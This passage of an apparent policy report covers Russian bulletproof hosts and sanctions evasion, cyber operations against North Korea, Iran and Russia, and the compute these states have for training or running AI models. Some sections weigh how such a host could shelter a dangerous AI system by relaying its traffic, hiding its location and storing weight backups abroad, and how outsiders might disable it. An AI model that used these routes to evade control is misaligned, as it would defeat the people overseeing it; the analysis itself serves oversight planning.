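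Changing company names serves the same purpose. Virtualine, a Russian-speaking host, also used the names Secury, Massgod, Spamhouse, Lanedo and Omegatech, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *“Bulletproof” website domain seized in international law enforcement operation* (2026). In March 2026 it advertised an "additional protection plan" for customers who were the subject of an official police request. Under the plan, Virtualine would move the customer's server to an unconnected shell company and turn it back on, so the police would have to start again with a new company.

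### Russian tolerance and its limits

Western officials and researchers often describe an informal bargain in which the Russian authorities leave cybercriminals alone as long as they spare Russian targets. The US State Department accuses Russia of offering cybercriminals "safe harbor" (Bruce, 2025, *Sanctioning Key Infrastructure Enabling Russia-Based Ransomware Attacks*). No published order or law sets out such a bargain, so the evidence for it is indirect.

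The best evidence is how long some operators have worked under names known to outsiders. Intel 471 has known since 2017 that Alexander Volosovik, the owner of Media Land, was the host who called himself "yalishanda" on criminal forums. The Australian Federal Police (2025) say his companies served cybercriminals for ten years. Criminals also behave as if there were a rule against attacking Russia and its neighbours. Russian-language forums commonly forbid such attacks, and some ransomware shuts down on computers set to Russian.

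There are also alleged links to the state. In 2019 the US Treasury said that the leader of Evil Corp, a Russian cybercrime group, had worked for the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. The Record reported that researchers had connected Aeza to Doppelgänger, a pro-Kremlin campaign that published fake articles imitating Western newspapers.

Russia's refusal to extradite suspects is weaker evidence, because its constitution forbids it to hand over any citizen. But Russia could prosecute them at home, and it sometimes does:

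- **REvil, 2022.** In January the FSB detained 14 alleged members of this ransomware group, which had attacked the American software company Kaseya. It said it was acting on an American request. Russian courts later convicted eight of them, mainly over stolen payment cards, and released four for time already served.
- **Aeza, 2025.** Russian authorities arrested the company's chief executive, Arsenii Penzev, and its general director, Yurii Bozoyan, over their involvement with BlackSprut, an online drug market, according to Okpara (2025), in *U.S. Treasury sanctions Russia-based bulletproof hosting provider for enabling cybercriminal activity*.
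- **Media Land, 2026.** A Moscow court put Volosovik under house arrest in a case about illegal payment instruments and related fraud.

These cases show that tolerance does not guarantee protection, even for a company linked to pro-Kremlin propaganda. They do not disprove the bargain, because none of the known charges is mainly about ransomware attacks on foreign companies. BlackSprut sold drugs in Russia, so hosting it harmed Russians. The REvil arrests are harder to reconcile with the bargain, but they came six weeks before the invasion of Ukraine, when Moscow was negotiating with Washington and had a reason to offer a concession.

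A simpler explanation for most of this may be that Russian police pursue the crimes Russians report and take little interest in the rest. On the scale of evidence set out earlier, long-term tolerance of some hosts is documented, but a deliberate bargain is conjecture.

### What the sanctions did

| Host | Sanctions | What it hosted, according to officials | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zservers | US, UK and Australia, 11 February 2025 | Servers for the LockBit ransomware group, data stolen from the Australian insurer Medibank | Dutch police seized 127 servers the next day |
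| Aeza | US, 1 July 2025 | BianLian ransomware, password-stealing programs, BlackSprut | Its addresses moved to another network and service continued |
| Media Land | US, UK and Australia, 19 November 2025; EU, 13 July 2026 | LockBit, BlackSuit and Play ransomware, attacks on American infrastructure | Its fast-flux service collapsed in April 2026 |

Zservers had a British front company, XHOST, and leased both servers and IP addresses to criminals. In 2022 a Russian cybercriminal bought some of the addresses, almost certainly for chat servers where LockBit's members discussed their operations, according to an official statement quoted in Security Affairs' *Dutch Police shut down bulletproof hosting provider Zservers and seized 127 servers*. Australia's sanctions on Zservers were its first cyber sanctions on an organisation, according to the law firm Willkie (2025). It is unclear which transit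 providers, if any, dropped Zservers, and how much of its business outside the Netherlands survived.

Aeza is the clearest case of a host that got around sanctions. Within weeks of the sanctions, the security company Silent Push detected Aeza's addresses moving to a different autonomous system. Such a move changes only the BGP announcement, so the servers can stay where they are. Anyone who had blocked Aeza by its old autonomous system number would have let the same machines back in.

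In November the US Treasury sanctioned Hypercore, which it called a front company for Aeza, according to the Associated Press' *New sanctions target Russian web hosting service over suspected ransomware operations* (2025). But Aeza was not on the EU's sanctions list when VSquare, an investigative outlet, reported on it, and a German company, Aurologic, was among its suppliers of connectivity. Qurium, a Swedish foundation that investigates online disinformation and published *Sanctioned, Still Connected*, told VSquare that sanctioned hosts transfer their infrastructure to new companies "within days".

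Media Land's fast-flux service appears to have kept running for about five months after the sanctions. In late April 2026 a customer complained on Exploit, a criminal forum, that the service had been down for several days, and the forum banned Volosovik. Intel 471 then found a Russian court record, dated 30 April, of an appeal over his house arrest. Regular customers left the service. The timing suggests that the Russian case brought it down, although no one has documented how.

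Western governments took further measures after the collapse. The European Union sanctioned Media Land on 13 July. A day later American prosecutors unsealed a 2024 indictment against Volosovik, two colleagues and two companies. They put the victims' losses at about $62 million, according to *FBI seizes ‘bulletproof’ hosting site accused of facilitating child abuse, money laundering* (Martin, 2026). The Ukrainian site InternetUA reported that the attacks hit dozens of businesses in more than 20 American states, but that the three defendants live in St Petersburg and are unlikely to face an American court.

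Intel 471 found that customers had moved to newer providers, some run by former resellers, which left the market more fragmented. A government that wants to take a server offline may therefore find that its host is too new to be on any sanctions list.

### Where the servers were

Many of the servers that Russian hosts rent out are in other countries. Zservers had machines in the United States, Bulgaria, the Netherlands and Finland as well as Russia, according to American sanctions data reported by ForkLog. According to Warminsky's *Dutch police say they took down 127 servers*, the police found the 127 servers in a commercial data center on Paul van Vlissingenstraat in Amsterdam. The servers also held traces of Conti, another ransomware group, and of botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. The police announced no arrests.

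The Netherlands attracts such hosts because it has plentiful data centers and fast connections to the rest of Europe. Western companies are also less suspicious of traffic from a Dutch address than from a Russian one. Security Affairs also blames weak Dutch laws and argues for rules that would make hosts check who their customers are.

Dutch financial investigators also made the largest seizure of 2026, taking more than 800 servers, some of them from data centers in Dronten and Schiphol-Rijk. The case involved Stark Industries, a host accused of enabling Russian cyber operations, which the European Union sanctioned in May 2025. Much of its infrastructure then passed to a Dutch hosting company that investigators regard as a front, according to teiss. On 18 May 2026 the investigators arrested two businessmen on suspicion of breaking the sanctions. One ran the Dutch company and the other was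 linked to a firm that allegedly supplied its internet connection.

Krebs on Security (2026) reproduced the message informing customers afterwards that their data was lost for good. The newspaper *de Volkskrant* had reviewed data on pro-Russian attacks against Danish government bodies in the week of Denmark's municipal elections in November 2025. The attackers used the two businessmen's networks more than any others. One of the men had denied knowing that pro-Russian criminals misused his servers.

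Dutch police had been investigating Zservers for about a year before the raid, and the Dutch seizure came about a year after the EU sanctions on Stark. The investigators were collecting evidence for a criminal case, so an operation in an emergency would not have to take as long.

Dutch police could not have seized a machine in Russia. One of the sanctioned Media Land companies is called Data Center Kirishi, and Kirishi is a town in the Leningrad region. The name suggests, but does not prove, that Media Land kept at least some of its machines there.

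### The Virtualine seizure

On 27 October 2026 the Justice Department announced that the FBI had seized Virtualine's main domain, virtualine.net, with help from Germany, the Netherlands and Britain. An American court could authorise the seizure wherever the servers were, because an American company runs the directory of all names ending in .net.

By then Virtualine had become popular with criminals who pay in cryptocurrency. The blockchain-analysis company TRM Labs calculated that in 2026 Virtualine had received almost a fifth of the illicit money flowing to the dozens of bulletproof hosts the company tracks, according to Kapko (2026), in *Officials seize domain of top bulletproof hosting provider Virtualine*. A Russian drug market accounted for nearly 44 percent of Virtualine's direct payments and ransomware for nearly 5 percent. Hosting similar drug customers had led to the arrests at Aeza,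 but no arrests at Virtualine are known. The Justice Department did not name Virtualine's operators, and they may not live in Russia.

The American announcement confirms only that Virtualine's domain was seized. According to the announcement, Virtualine was still hosting a website at the center of the case. CNews reported that Virtualine had also lost most of its servers. TRM Labs cautioned that losing a domain makes a host harder for customers to find but does not show that its servers have stopped.

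### Could such a host shelter an AI system?

The bulletproof hosts in these cases sold ordinary servers for malware, phishing pages, stolen files and relayed traffic. None of the cases documents one renting out AI accelerators at scale.

Their business model also suits accelerators badly, because it depends on machines cheap enough to lose. If an ordinary server costs about $3,000, the 127 that Dutch police took from Zservers were worth roughly $400,000. The same number of eight-chip H100 servers, at the Indian exporter's price of $270,000 each, would have cost $34 million. A host could avoid that risk by renting accelerators from a legitimate cloud company through a front and subletting them, but the cloud company could switch them off.

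Ordinary servers can still run a mid-sized model slowly. The 70-billion-weight model from the earlier examples, shrunk to 35 gigabytes, fits in the memory of a well-equipped server. Such a server might read its memory at about 200 gigabytes a second, so generating each token would take at least 0.17 seconds and a 1,000-token answer about three minutes. Processing long documents is a bigger problem. At 3 trillion operations a second, a plausible speed for a server without accelerators, the model would need almost eight minutes to process a 10,000-token document. These speeds are tolerable for writing a few phishing emails but not for an AI agent that must read thousands of pages.

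A bulletproof host would be more useful to an AI system that did its computing elsewhere. The host could relay the system's traffic and hide its location, as such hosts already do for ransomware groups. A host like Zservers, with machines in five countries, could also store backup copies of the system's weights where a raid in Amsterdam wouldn't reach them.

How long the host would protect such a system might depend on whom the system harmed. Judging by Media Land's ten years in business, the Russian authorities could leave it alone for a long time if it attacked only foreign companies. If it also stole from Russian banks, they would have a reason to act, and they can arrest the host's owner, as Volosovik's case shows. Foreign governments would therefore be more likely to get Moscow's help by presenting evidence of Russian victims than evidence of victims in their own countries.

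## Cyber operations that disrupted networks in the three countries

When a host government will not help, outsiders can try to disrupt machines in its country over the network. Governments, activist groups and one American acting alone have done this to North Korea, Iran and Russia since 2014. Most of the targets were working again within hours or days. The operations that did more lasting damage usually destroyed stored data, which required the attackers to get inside the victim's network first. No operation is publicly known to have disabled an AI cluster.

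### North Korea

North Korea went offline at about 2 a.m. Pyongyang time on 23 December 2014, shortly after the United States blamed it for a break-in at the film studio Sony Pictures and promised a response. The monitoring company Dyn measured an outage of 9 hours and 31 minutes, while CloudFlare put it at 9 hours and 50 minutes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *North Korea back online* (2014). Another monitor counted seven interruptions in two days, as Satter (2014) reported in *NKorea outage a case study in online uncertainties*.

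The outage may not have been an attack. Dyn's chief scientist said the routes had repeatedly dropped and returned beforehand, which is typical of a network under attack but can also happen in a power failure. American officials would not say whether the United States was responsible. An account linked to the hacker movement Anonymous briefly claimed responsibility, and so did several obscure groups. In March 2015 Michael McCaul, who chaired the homeland security committee of the US House of Representatives, called the outage a response to the Sony hack, but the US government never confirmed this.

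Technical ability does not narrow the list of suspects. A researcher told Satter that North Korea's total bandwidth was about 2.5 gigabits per second. The week before, a London teenager had pleaded guilty to an attack 120 times that size.

Another outage, on 27 December, lasted at least two hours. Xinhua's reporters in North Korea found the mobile 3G network down too, according to *N. Korea suffers another Internet shutdown* (2014). If all mobile service had failed, the cause was probably inside the country, because flooding the foreign link would not stop domestic calls. But an attack would be an equally good explanation if the reporters meant only that their phones had lost internet access.

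Officials told the Washington Post that US Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, had flooded the servers of North Korea's Reconnaissance General Bureau with traffic and choked off their internet access. A *denial-of-service attack* like this makes a machine unreachable by sending it more traffic than it can handle. The operation ran from 22 to 30 September 2017, according to SecurityWeek's *U.S. Cyber Command Launched DDoS Attack Against North Korea*. The officials described the effects as temporary and not destructive, although some North Korean hackers complained that they could not work.

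The evidence for this operation comes from anonymous officials, who may have wanted Pyongyang to hear their account. No outsider has published measurements of the effect, which was probably modest because Recorded Future had found that summer that most of North Korea's state hacking came from abroad. Flooding servers in Pyongyang would have interfered with the bureau's control over those hackers but not with their own connections.

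In January 2022 one man disrupted North Korea's internet, which failed on the 14th and again for about six hours on the 26th. Junade Ali told Smith (2022, *N.Korean internet downed by suspected cyber attacks*) that at the worst point no traffic could get in or out. Email servers were accessible again within hours, but the sites of the foreign ministry and the airline Air Koryo took longer to recover. Ali had seen connections slow down, then individual servers fail, and finally the main routers disappear. He took this order as a sign of overload, since a power cut would have stopped everything at once.

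A week later an American hacker calling himself P4x told Wired that he was responsible and showed it screen recordings as evidence. In 2024 he gave his name as Alejandro Caceres. North Korean hackers had targeted him a year before the outages, and he acted after the FBI ignored his report, according to Phaup (2022). He had found known but unpatched flaws in the servers and routers that the whole country's connection depended on. His account matches what Ali saw, so it is better supported than any of the claims about 2014.

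North Korea's networks have not become much harder to disrupt since then, as the October 2026 flood showed. The June 2025 outage, however, probably had an internal cause.

### Iran's banks and its largest crypto exchange

On 17 June 2025, during the twelve-day war with Israel, a cyberattack knocked the main data center of Iran's state-owned Bank Sepah offline and appeared to corrupt its stored data. Engineers switched to the backup site and found the same damage. Hamidreza Amouzegar, a manager at the banking-software company Dotin, described this in a LinkedIn post that Iran International's *Wartime cyberattack wiped data from two major Iranian banks, expert says* (2025) translated. A second bank, Pasargad, was also hit.

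Predatory Sparrow, a hacking group that many researchers link to Israel, said it had destroyed Sepah's data because the bank helped pay for Iran's military and nuclear programs. Israel has not confirmed any connection. The group did not claim the attack on Pasargad.

Dotin had a data center that fits in a suitcase and can process card payments for short periods. Pasargad already had one and restored limited service by the early hours of 19 June. Sepah did not, and its basic card service returned on 20 June, after engineers rebuilt the system from partial offline backups. Amouzegar said Sepah fully recovered on 27 June.

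That date is doubtful. On 29 June, Iran International's *Banking disruptions persist in Iran after cyberattacks target major banks* (2025) reported that online banking and cash machines at both banks were still largely unavailable. It cited the Iranian news site Rouydad 24, which said malware in Sepah's systems was preventing engineers from restoring the backups. Amouzegar may have meant only the bank's core system, and his company had a product to promote. The evidence that data was destroyed at both Sepah sites is mainly his account and the attackers' claim, but an outage of at least ten days is hard to explain without serious damage.

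A day after the Sepah attack, Predatory Sparrow took more than $90 million from Nobitex, Iran's largest cryptocurrency exchange. It sent the coins to addresses that nobody is believed to hold the keys to, so it destroyed the money rather than stealing it. This loss is easier to verify than the damage at Sepah because the transfers are on a public ledger. Nobitex's chief executive put the loss at about $100 million. An analyst at Elliptic told Fortune (2025) that others had repeatedly linked the group to Israeli operatives. Nobitex began to reopen on 29 June, at first without trading, deposits or withdrawals, according to The Block's *Iranian crypto exchange Nobitex begins restoring service following $90 million exploit* (2025).

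Iranian banks suffered further disruption on 13 June 2026, two months after the bombing ended, when a cyberattack hit communications equipment shared by Bank Melli, Bank Tejarat, Bank Saderat and the Export Development Bank. Officials said the attack had not deleted any data (Dawn, *Iran says limited cyberattack disrupts services at four banks, state media says*, 2026). They also said that card payments at Tejarat and Saderat were fully restored by the next day (Xinhua, *"Limited" cyberattack disrupts 4 Iranian banks' services, no data leakage reported*, 2026).

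Mobile and internet banking at all four banks was still widely down on 19 June, however, and officials had begun to blame a technical fault, according to bne IntelliNews' *Iran's four major banks face sixth day of service hacks* (2026). On 23 June, officials said, new cyberattacks hit Melli, Saderat and Tejarat. The state company that runs their card systems suspended all card operations at the three banks to keep the intruders from getting further, Dawn's *Iran says card-based banking hit by cyberattack on three lenders* (2026) reported. This precaution caused some of the disruption. The attackers are unknown, and how much of the disruption an attack caused is also unknown because the official explanation changed within a week.

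### The 2026 war in Iran

The United States has acknowledged using cyber operations at the start of the war. On 2 March General Dan Caine, the country's top military officer, said that cyber and space operations had disrupted Iran's communications and sensor networks and left it unable to "see, coordinate or respond effectively". The disruption is plausible, but the description of its effect is exaggerated, since Iran responded with large missile and drone attacks on Israel and on American bases in the Gulf.

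The best-described operations gathered intelligence. Israel had access to nearly all of Tehran's traffic cameras and had deeply penetrated the mobile phone networks, according to Financial Times reporting summarised in *The Four Hour Cyber War on Iran* (Uren, 2026). The attackers used this access to confirm that Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei's 28 February meeting was going ahead, then killed him there in an airstrike. They also disrupted mobile service near his compound so that nobody could warn his guards. These details come from unnamed sources, and nobody has published how long the phones were out.

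Hackers also sent messages to users of BadeSaba, a popular prayer app, urging soldiers to lay down their weapons, and anti-government messages appeared on the site of the state news agency IRNA. Outsiders could see these messages, but there was no known damage to infrastructure.

There is less evidence for the larger claims. SecurityWeek cites reports of "deep intrusions" into Iranian energy and aviation systems, in what some called the largest cyberattack in history. None of those reports established what stopped working or for how long. CSIS's *Demystifying Iranian Cyber Operations in the U.S.-Iran Conflict* described it as unclear who had shut down Iran's internet, though the evidence from the gateway points to the Iranian government.

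In April, Iranian state media claimed that network devices from Cisco, Juniper, Fortinet and MikroTik had rebooted or dropped offline during American strikes, although the country was largely cut off from the global internet at the time. They blamed hidden backdoors or malware planted in advance, as Thubron reports in *Iran claims US botnets or backdoors disabled routers*. If true, this would be the closest known case to disabling an isolated data center. But the Fars news agency did not specify which attack it meant, according to Arab Times' *Iran Says U.S.-Made Network Devices Failed Simultaneously During Attack* (2026). Fars also called the equipment American, although MikroTik is Latvian. Nobody has published logs or made a failed device available for examination, and bomb damage or power cuts could also make many routers fail together.

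### Russia

In November 2018 Cyber Command blocked internet access for the Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg that ran fake American social media accounts. The Washington Post reported in February 2019 that the block began on the day of the US midterm elections and lasted a day or so, while officials counted the votes. President Trump confirmed in 2020 that he had authorised it.

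A Russian news site tied to the agency said the attackers had damaged an office server and two of its four hard drives and had wiped rented servers in Sweden and Estonia, but it called the operation a complete failure. Neither government has confirmed that damage. The agency was active again soon afterwards, but the operation was only meant to keep it quiet during one election.

Ukrainian and Belarusian groups have done more visible harm since the invasion of Ukraine. On the night of 7 January 2025 the Ukrainian Cyber Alliance attacked Nodex, an internet provider in St Petersburg. The group said it had copied Nodex's data and wiped its equipment, leaving no backups. The monitoring group NetBlocks saw Nodex's fixed and mobile services collapse, and the company told customers that the attack had destroyed its network. The Alliance appears to have been wrong about the backups, because Nodex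 said it was using them to restore its systems. Within days Nodex had its core network running and began to reconnect customers.

Aeroflot, Russia's state-controlled airline, cancelled more than 50 return flights on 28 July 2025. Two groups, Silent Crow and the Belarusian Cyber Partisans, said they had spent a year inside its network and had destroyed about 7,000 physical and virtual servers. Russian prosecutors confirmed that a cyberattack had caused the disruption, but did not confirm the number of servers. Aeroflot's flights were close to normal the next day. The attackers may have wiped many office systems that flights do not depend on, but Aeroflot probably could not have restored its schedule so quickly if it had lost everything they listed.

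In January 2024, Ukraine's military intelligence agency said that volunteer hackers had wiped 280 servers at Planeta, a Russian state center that processes data from weather satellites. It said they had also disabled the center's supercomputers and the cooling and emergency power in its main building. No public evidence from Planeta or independent investigators confirms these claims.

### How long recovery took

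The table leaves out the Planeta attack and the alleged router failures in Iran, because nobody has confirmed the damage.

| Type | Operation | Thought responsible | Time to recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flooding a link | North Korea, December 2014 (attack not confirmed) | Unknown | 9.5 hours, then shorter outages |
| Flooding a link | Reconnaissance General Bureau, September 2017 | United States | Unknown; the flood lasted about eight days |
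| Flooding a link | North Korea, 26 January 2022 | Alejandro Caceres | About six hours, longer for some sites |
| Flooding a link | North Korea, October 2026 | Unknown | 32 hours, on and off |
| Blocking access, method not disclosed | Internet Research Agency, November 2018 | United States | A day or two |
| Destroying data | Bank Sepah, June 2025 | Predatory Sparrow | Three days for basic card payments, at least ten for the rest |
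| Destroying funds | Nobitex, June 2025 | Predatory Sparrow | 11 days until it began to reopen; the coins are gone |
| Destroying data | Nodex, January 2025 | Ukrainian Cyber Alliance | Days |
| Destroying data | Aeroflot, July 2025 | Silent Crow and Cyber Partisans | About a day for flights, unknown for other systems |
| Disabling equipment | Mobile service near Khamenei's compound, February 2026 | Israel | Unknown |
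| Unclear | Four Iranian banks, June 2026 | Unknown | More than six days |

These cases are not a representative sample, because attackers publicize their successes and victims hide what they can. An intelligence service that ruined a military computer would probably keep it secret. The recovery times also come from organisations that urgently needed to get back online and had the staff and spare equipment to do so.

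### Could an operation like these stop a dangerous AI system?

Flooding a link would interrupt an AI system's contact with the outside world for as long as the flood lasted. That could matter a lot if the system was attacking a foreign power grid at the time, but the computers would keep running, as they would after a cable was cut. The method also depends on a narrow connection. It has worked repeatedly against North Korea's 1,024 addresses, but an attacker could not flood all of Russia's links in the same way, and would have to know which address the system was using.

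Destroying data would do less damage to an AI system than it did to Bank Sepah. A bank needs a record of every transaction up to the moment of the attack, and Amouzegar put the loss from one missing day of data at more than 30 million transactions. A finished model's weights don't change, so a six-month-old copy works as well as a new one. An operator with a copy stored offline could wipe the infected servers, reload the model and be running it again within days.

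A model still in training is more vulnerable. If an attacker deleted every saved point five months into a six-month run, the operator would have to start again. But a saved point for the 70-billion-weight model in the earlier examples takes up roughly a terabyte, which fits on one portable drive. Keeping a weekly copy offline would limit the loss to a week of training.

Disabling the accelerators would do the most lasting damage, because a sanctioned owner would struggle to replace them. No one is publicly known to have done this to a cluster. The best precedent is Stuxnet, malware that damaged about 1,000 uranium centrifuges at Natanz, in Iran, in 2009 and 2010. The computers that controlled the centrifuges had no internet connection, and the malware probably got in on portable drives. Researchers and journalists attribute it to the United States and Israel, which have never acknowledged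 it. The attack took years of preparation and detailed knowledge of the equipment, and Iran replaced the centrifuges within months.

The United States tried a similar attack on North Korea's nuclear program at about the same time, Reuters reported in 2015, but failed because it could not get the malware onto the central machines. A small AI cluster in Pyongyang with no outside connection would present the same problem. Its operators would have to bring in models and software from outside, and an intruder could use those deliveries to get in, but only if the intruder already knew that the cluster existed and who supplied it.

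The need for prior access also makes these operations slow to prepare. The Aeroflot hackers claimed to have spent a year inside the airline's network, and Israel spent years gathering intelligence on Tehran. Uren cites figures from the security company CrowdStrike showing that intruders now take half an hour on average to move from the first machine they enter to others, down from 48 minutes a year earlier. That speeds up the later stages of an attack but does not help intruders get into a building with no outside connection. A government that discovered a dangerous system could not count on disabling it within days unless its hackers were already inside.

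Attackers may lose access soon after an attack begins. RUSI's *Fog, Proxies and Uncertainty* notes that in Ukraine and Venezuela cyber operations mattered most at the start of a campaign. According to Uren, this is because an effective attack pushes the victim towards drastic measures such as shutting down the internet. The operator of an AI site could disconnect it, and the attacker would then lose access and be unable to see what was happening there. Forcing the system offline might still be enough if the main worry was harm to foreign networks.

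The 2026 war suggests that hackers can be used to gather intelligence as well as to disrupt networks. The Soufan Center (2026) judged that the access to Tehran's traffic cameras was probably the most influential cyber operation of the war. The access did no damage but helped the attackers work out where people would be. The same kind of access could reveal which unmarked building receives servers, who works there and when its power use jumped. Satellite images would miss all of this at a site with a few hundred accelerators. A government could then decide whether to pressure the host, cut off the supplier or bomb the building.

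## Could these states train or run a dangerous AI system?

On the public evidence, only Russia could train a strong 2026 model in under a year, and only if it had gathered all its reported accelerators in one place. Running a finished model takes far less computing power. Russia could run hundreds of copies of a very large model, Iran perhaps a handful, and North Korea could run at least one, slowly, on ordinary servers. How quickly outsiders would have to act depends on these capabilities.

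### Training from scratch

A useful yardstick is 10²⁶ operations. Most Claude models released in 2026 took less than that to train, including some that set performance records. This comes from Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), which reports on a December post by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. The figure covers later rounds of training as well as the first, as backslashN (2026) noted on the forum LessWrong.

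Yandex's Chervonenkis, the largest machine that a Russian owner has described, has 1,592 A100s. At 40 percent of peak speed, they perform 1,592 × 312 trillion × 0.4, or about 2 × 10¹⁷, operations a second. They would need 5 × 10⁸ seconds, or about 16 years, for the whole run. The table repeats the calculation for other hardware. Its last two columns assume that the run starts a year later, when better methods have cut the number of operations needed for an equally capable model to a third or a sixth.

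| Hardware | H100-equivalents | Starting now | A year later, one-third of the operations | A year later, one-sixth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea: 36 RTX 2070s | 1.1 | 7,300 years | 2,400 years | 1,200 years |
| North Korea: 300 smuggled H100s (hypothetical) | 300 | 27 years | 9 years | 4.5 years |
| Iran: 100 H100-equivalents (assumed) | 100 | 80 years | 27 years | 13 years |
| Russia: Chervonenkis | 500 | 16 years | 5.3 years | 2.7 years |
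| Russia: seven published clusters | 1,800 | 4.5 years | 18 months | 9 months |
| Russia: those clusters plus the H100s from India | 9,800 | 10 months | 3 months | 7 weeks |

xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 chips, could do the same work in 15 days.

The two Russian totals are optimistic because they treat machines in different cities, with different owners, as one cluster. Developers also use a lot of computing on experiments and failed runs before the final one. However, H100s, unlike A100s, can train with 8-bit numbers, at up to twice the speed assumed here, which could reduce the time in the last row to five or six months.

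An industry estimate gives a similar range. www1.ru's *AI Market in Russia Lacks Video Cards* (2025) estimated that Russian data centers had about 10,000 graphics processors and named the A100 and H100 as the most popular models for AI. Ten thousand A100s would take two and a half years to complete the run, and ten thousand H100s would take about ten months. But the seven clusters and the Indian shipments total roughly 14,500 chips. Either the estimate omitted some chips, or many of the H100s never went into ordinary data centers.

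Executives at Rostelecom and MTS thought Russia would need 70,000 graphics processors by 2030. A single cluster of 70,000 H100s could finish the training run in six weeks. Recorded imports have since fallen.

### How better methods shorten the wait

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates how fast AI training is becoming more efficient. It combines the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a capability score, C, for each model, and fits the formula C = k log F + b. Here F is the number of training operations, k is the benefit of extra computing, and b is the quality of the methods and data.

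To find k, they compared models within each of three generations of Meta's Llama, where the methods were the same and only the computing varied. k averaged 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The operations needed to reach a given score therefore fell each year by a factor of exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6.

That figure is uncertain because it depends heavily on k. Llama 2 alone gives a factor of 4 and Llama 3.1 alone a factor of 20, and the full range runs from 1 (no improvement) to 50. Other estimates are lower. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay, quotes three between about 3 and 4, although one is based on the price of running models rather than training them.

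A sanctioned state would be catching up with existing models, which may be easier than advancing the frontier. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates the gain in algorithmic efficiency at 16 to 60 times a year for models released between 2023 and 2025. Part of the difference between this estimate and Ho and colleagues' may come from *distillation*, in which a new model learns from the output of a stronger one. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models.

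With gains of this size, an operator with few chips would finish sooner by waiting before it starts training. If the operations needed fall to a third each year, the quickest plan on Chervonenkis is to wait 2.6 years and then train for 11 months. The model would be ready in 3.5 years, compared with 16 if training started now. If the operations needed fall to a sixth each year, the total is about 2.4 years.

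All this assumes that the operator learns the new methods. Leading companies keep many of theirs secret, though developers of open-weight models publish a good deal. Even with these methods, the operator would fall further behind the frontier. Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods alone add about 0.3 units of capability a year on fixed hardware, while the leading models gain 0.55 units a year, roughly the step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5.

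The yardstick of 10²⁶ operations may be too low for the most dangerous systems. In a reply to backslashN, the commenter Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Anthropic's statement covers "most" models, so its strongest ones may have used more. He considered a case in which Claude Fable 5 needed 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Training it with the best Russian total would take two and a half years rather than ten months. Nesov also thought that methods introduced in 2026 might have cut the requirement to about a third, which would bring it back to 10²⁶.

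A state can skip most of this work by starting with someone else's model and improving it through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training rewards successful attempts. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this stage does not affect pretraining loss, a measure of how well the raw model predicts text. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own capability index.

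Much of reinforcement learning consists of running the model to produce attempts. Separate sites can share that work more easily than pretraining, so reinforcement learning would suit a country with scattered clusters. But the scores do not measure how much computing the gains took, so they do not prove that a few hundred accelerators would be enough.

### Running a finished model

A state that already had a model with a trillion weights could fit it in the memory of two servers with eight 80-gigabyte GPUs each. Stored at 8 bits, or one byte, per weight, the model takes up one terabyte, which leaves 280 of the servers' 1,280 gigabytes for working data. At half a byte per weight, one server is enough.

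Renting 16 H100s would cost about $330,000 a year, based on the March 2026 contract price of $2.35 per GPU per hour in SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*.

One copy of the model can do the work of many people. The chips have to read the weights for every token, but each time they read a weight they can use it for several tasks. At two operations per weight, a token takes 2 × 10¹² operations, so 16 H100s at 40 percent of peak speed can produce about 3,200 tokens a second. That would support roughly 100 AI agents (programs that pursue a task over many steps) at 30 tokens a second each. But the agents would share only 280 gigabytes of memory, so they could not all keep long documents in memory at once.

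Russia could run many such copies. Chervonenkis has 199 servers with 80-gigabyte chips, enough for 99 copies. Lyapunov's 137 servers have 40-gigabyte chips, according to ICT.Moscow, so each copy needs four servers and the machine can hold 34. Sber's Christofari Neo has more than 700 of the 80-gigabyte chips, enough for 43 copies. The 998 H100 servers from India could hold 499 copies, or about 50,000 agents. Ordinary customers can also rent suitable hardware, since the Russian cloud company Selectel says it has added the H100 and H200 to its service.

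Iran's position is much less certain. A hundred 80-gigabyte accelerators would hold six copies of the model, but nobody outside the country knows whether Iran has that many working after the war.

The 36 gaming cards in the North Korean example have 288 gigabytes of memory in total, too little to hold a trillion-weight model even at half a byte per weight. However, many recent models use only a small part of their weights for each token. Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model with about a trillion weights, uses about 32 billion. An ordinary server with more than a terabyte of memory, reading it at 200 gigabytes a second, could produce a token in 0.16 seconds and a 1,000-token answer in under three minutes. North Korea would not need AI accelerators for that, but it would need them to run more than one or two agents at a useful speed.

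| One terabyte sent over | Time |
|---|---|
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours |
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours |
| 2.5 gigabits a second, North Korea's estimated total in 2014 | 53 minutes |

So even North Korea's narrow connection could bring in such a model within a day without taking much capacity from other users.

The number of agents a given set of chips can support also grows each year. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that the price of a given level of performance on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software tests had fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Some of that fall came from cheaper hardware and competition, which would not help a state with fixed hardware. The paper estimates that better algorithms alone account for about a threefold improvement a year, so chips that support 100 agents now would support about 300 a year later.

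### How a capable model could arrive

The simplest route is to download an open-weight model. SemiAnalysis reports that two Chinese ones, Kimi K2.5 and GLM, sharply increased the use of open models in 2026. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, warns that a developer cannot recall an open-weight model once it is public and that users can remove its safeguards more easily than a closed model's. The Kimsuky hackers whose logs Genians analysed had already installed programs for running such models. All three states can download open-weight models today, but these are some months behind the best closed models.

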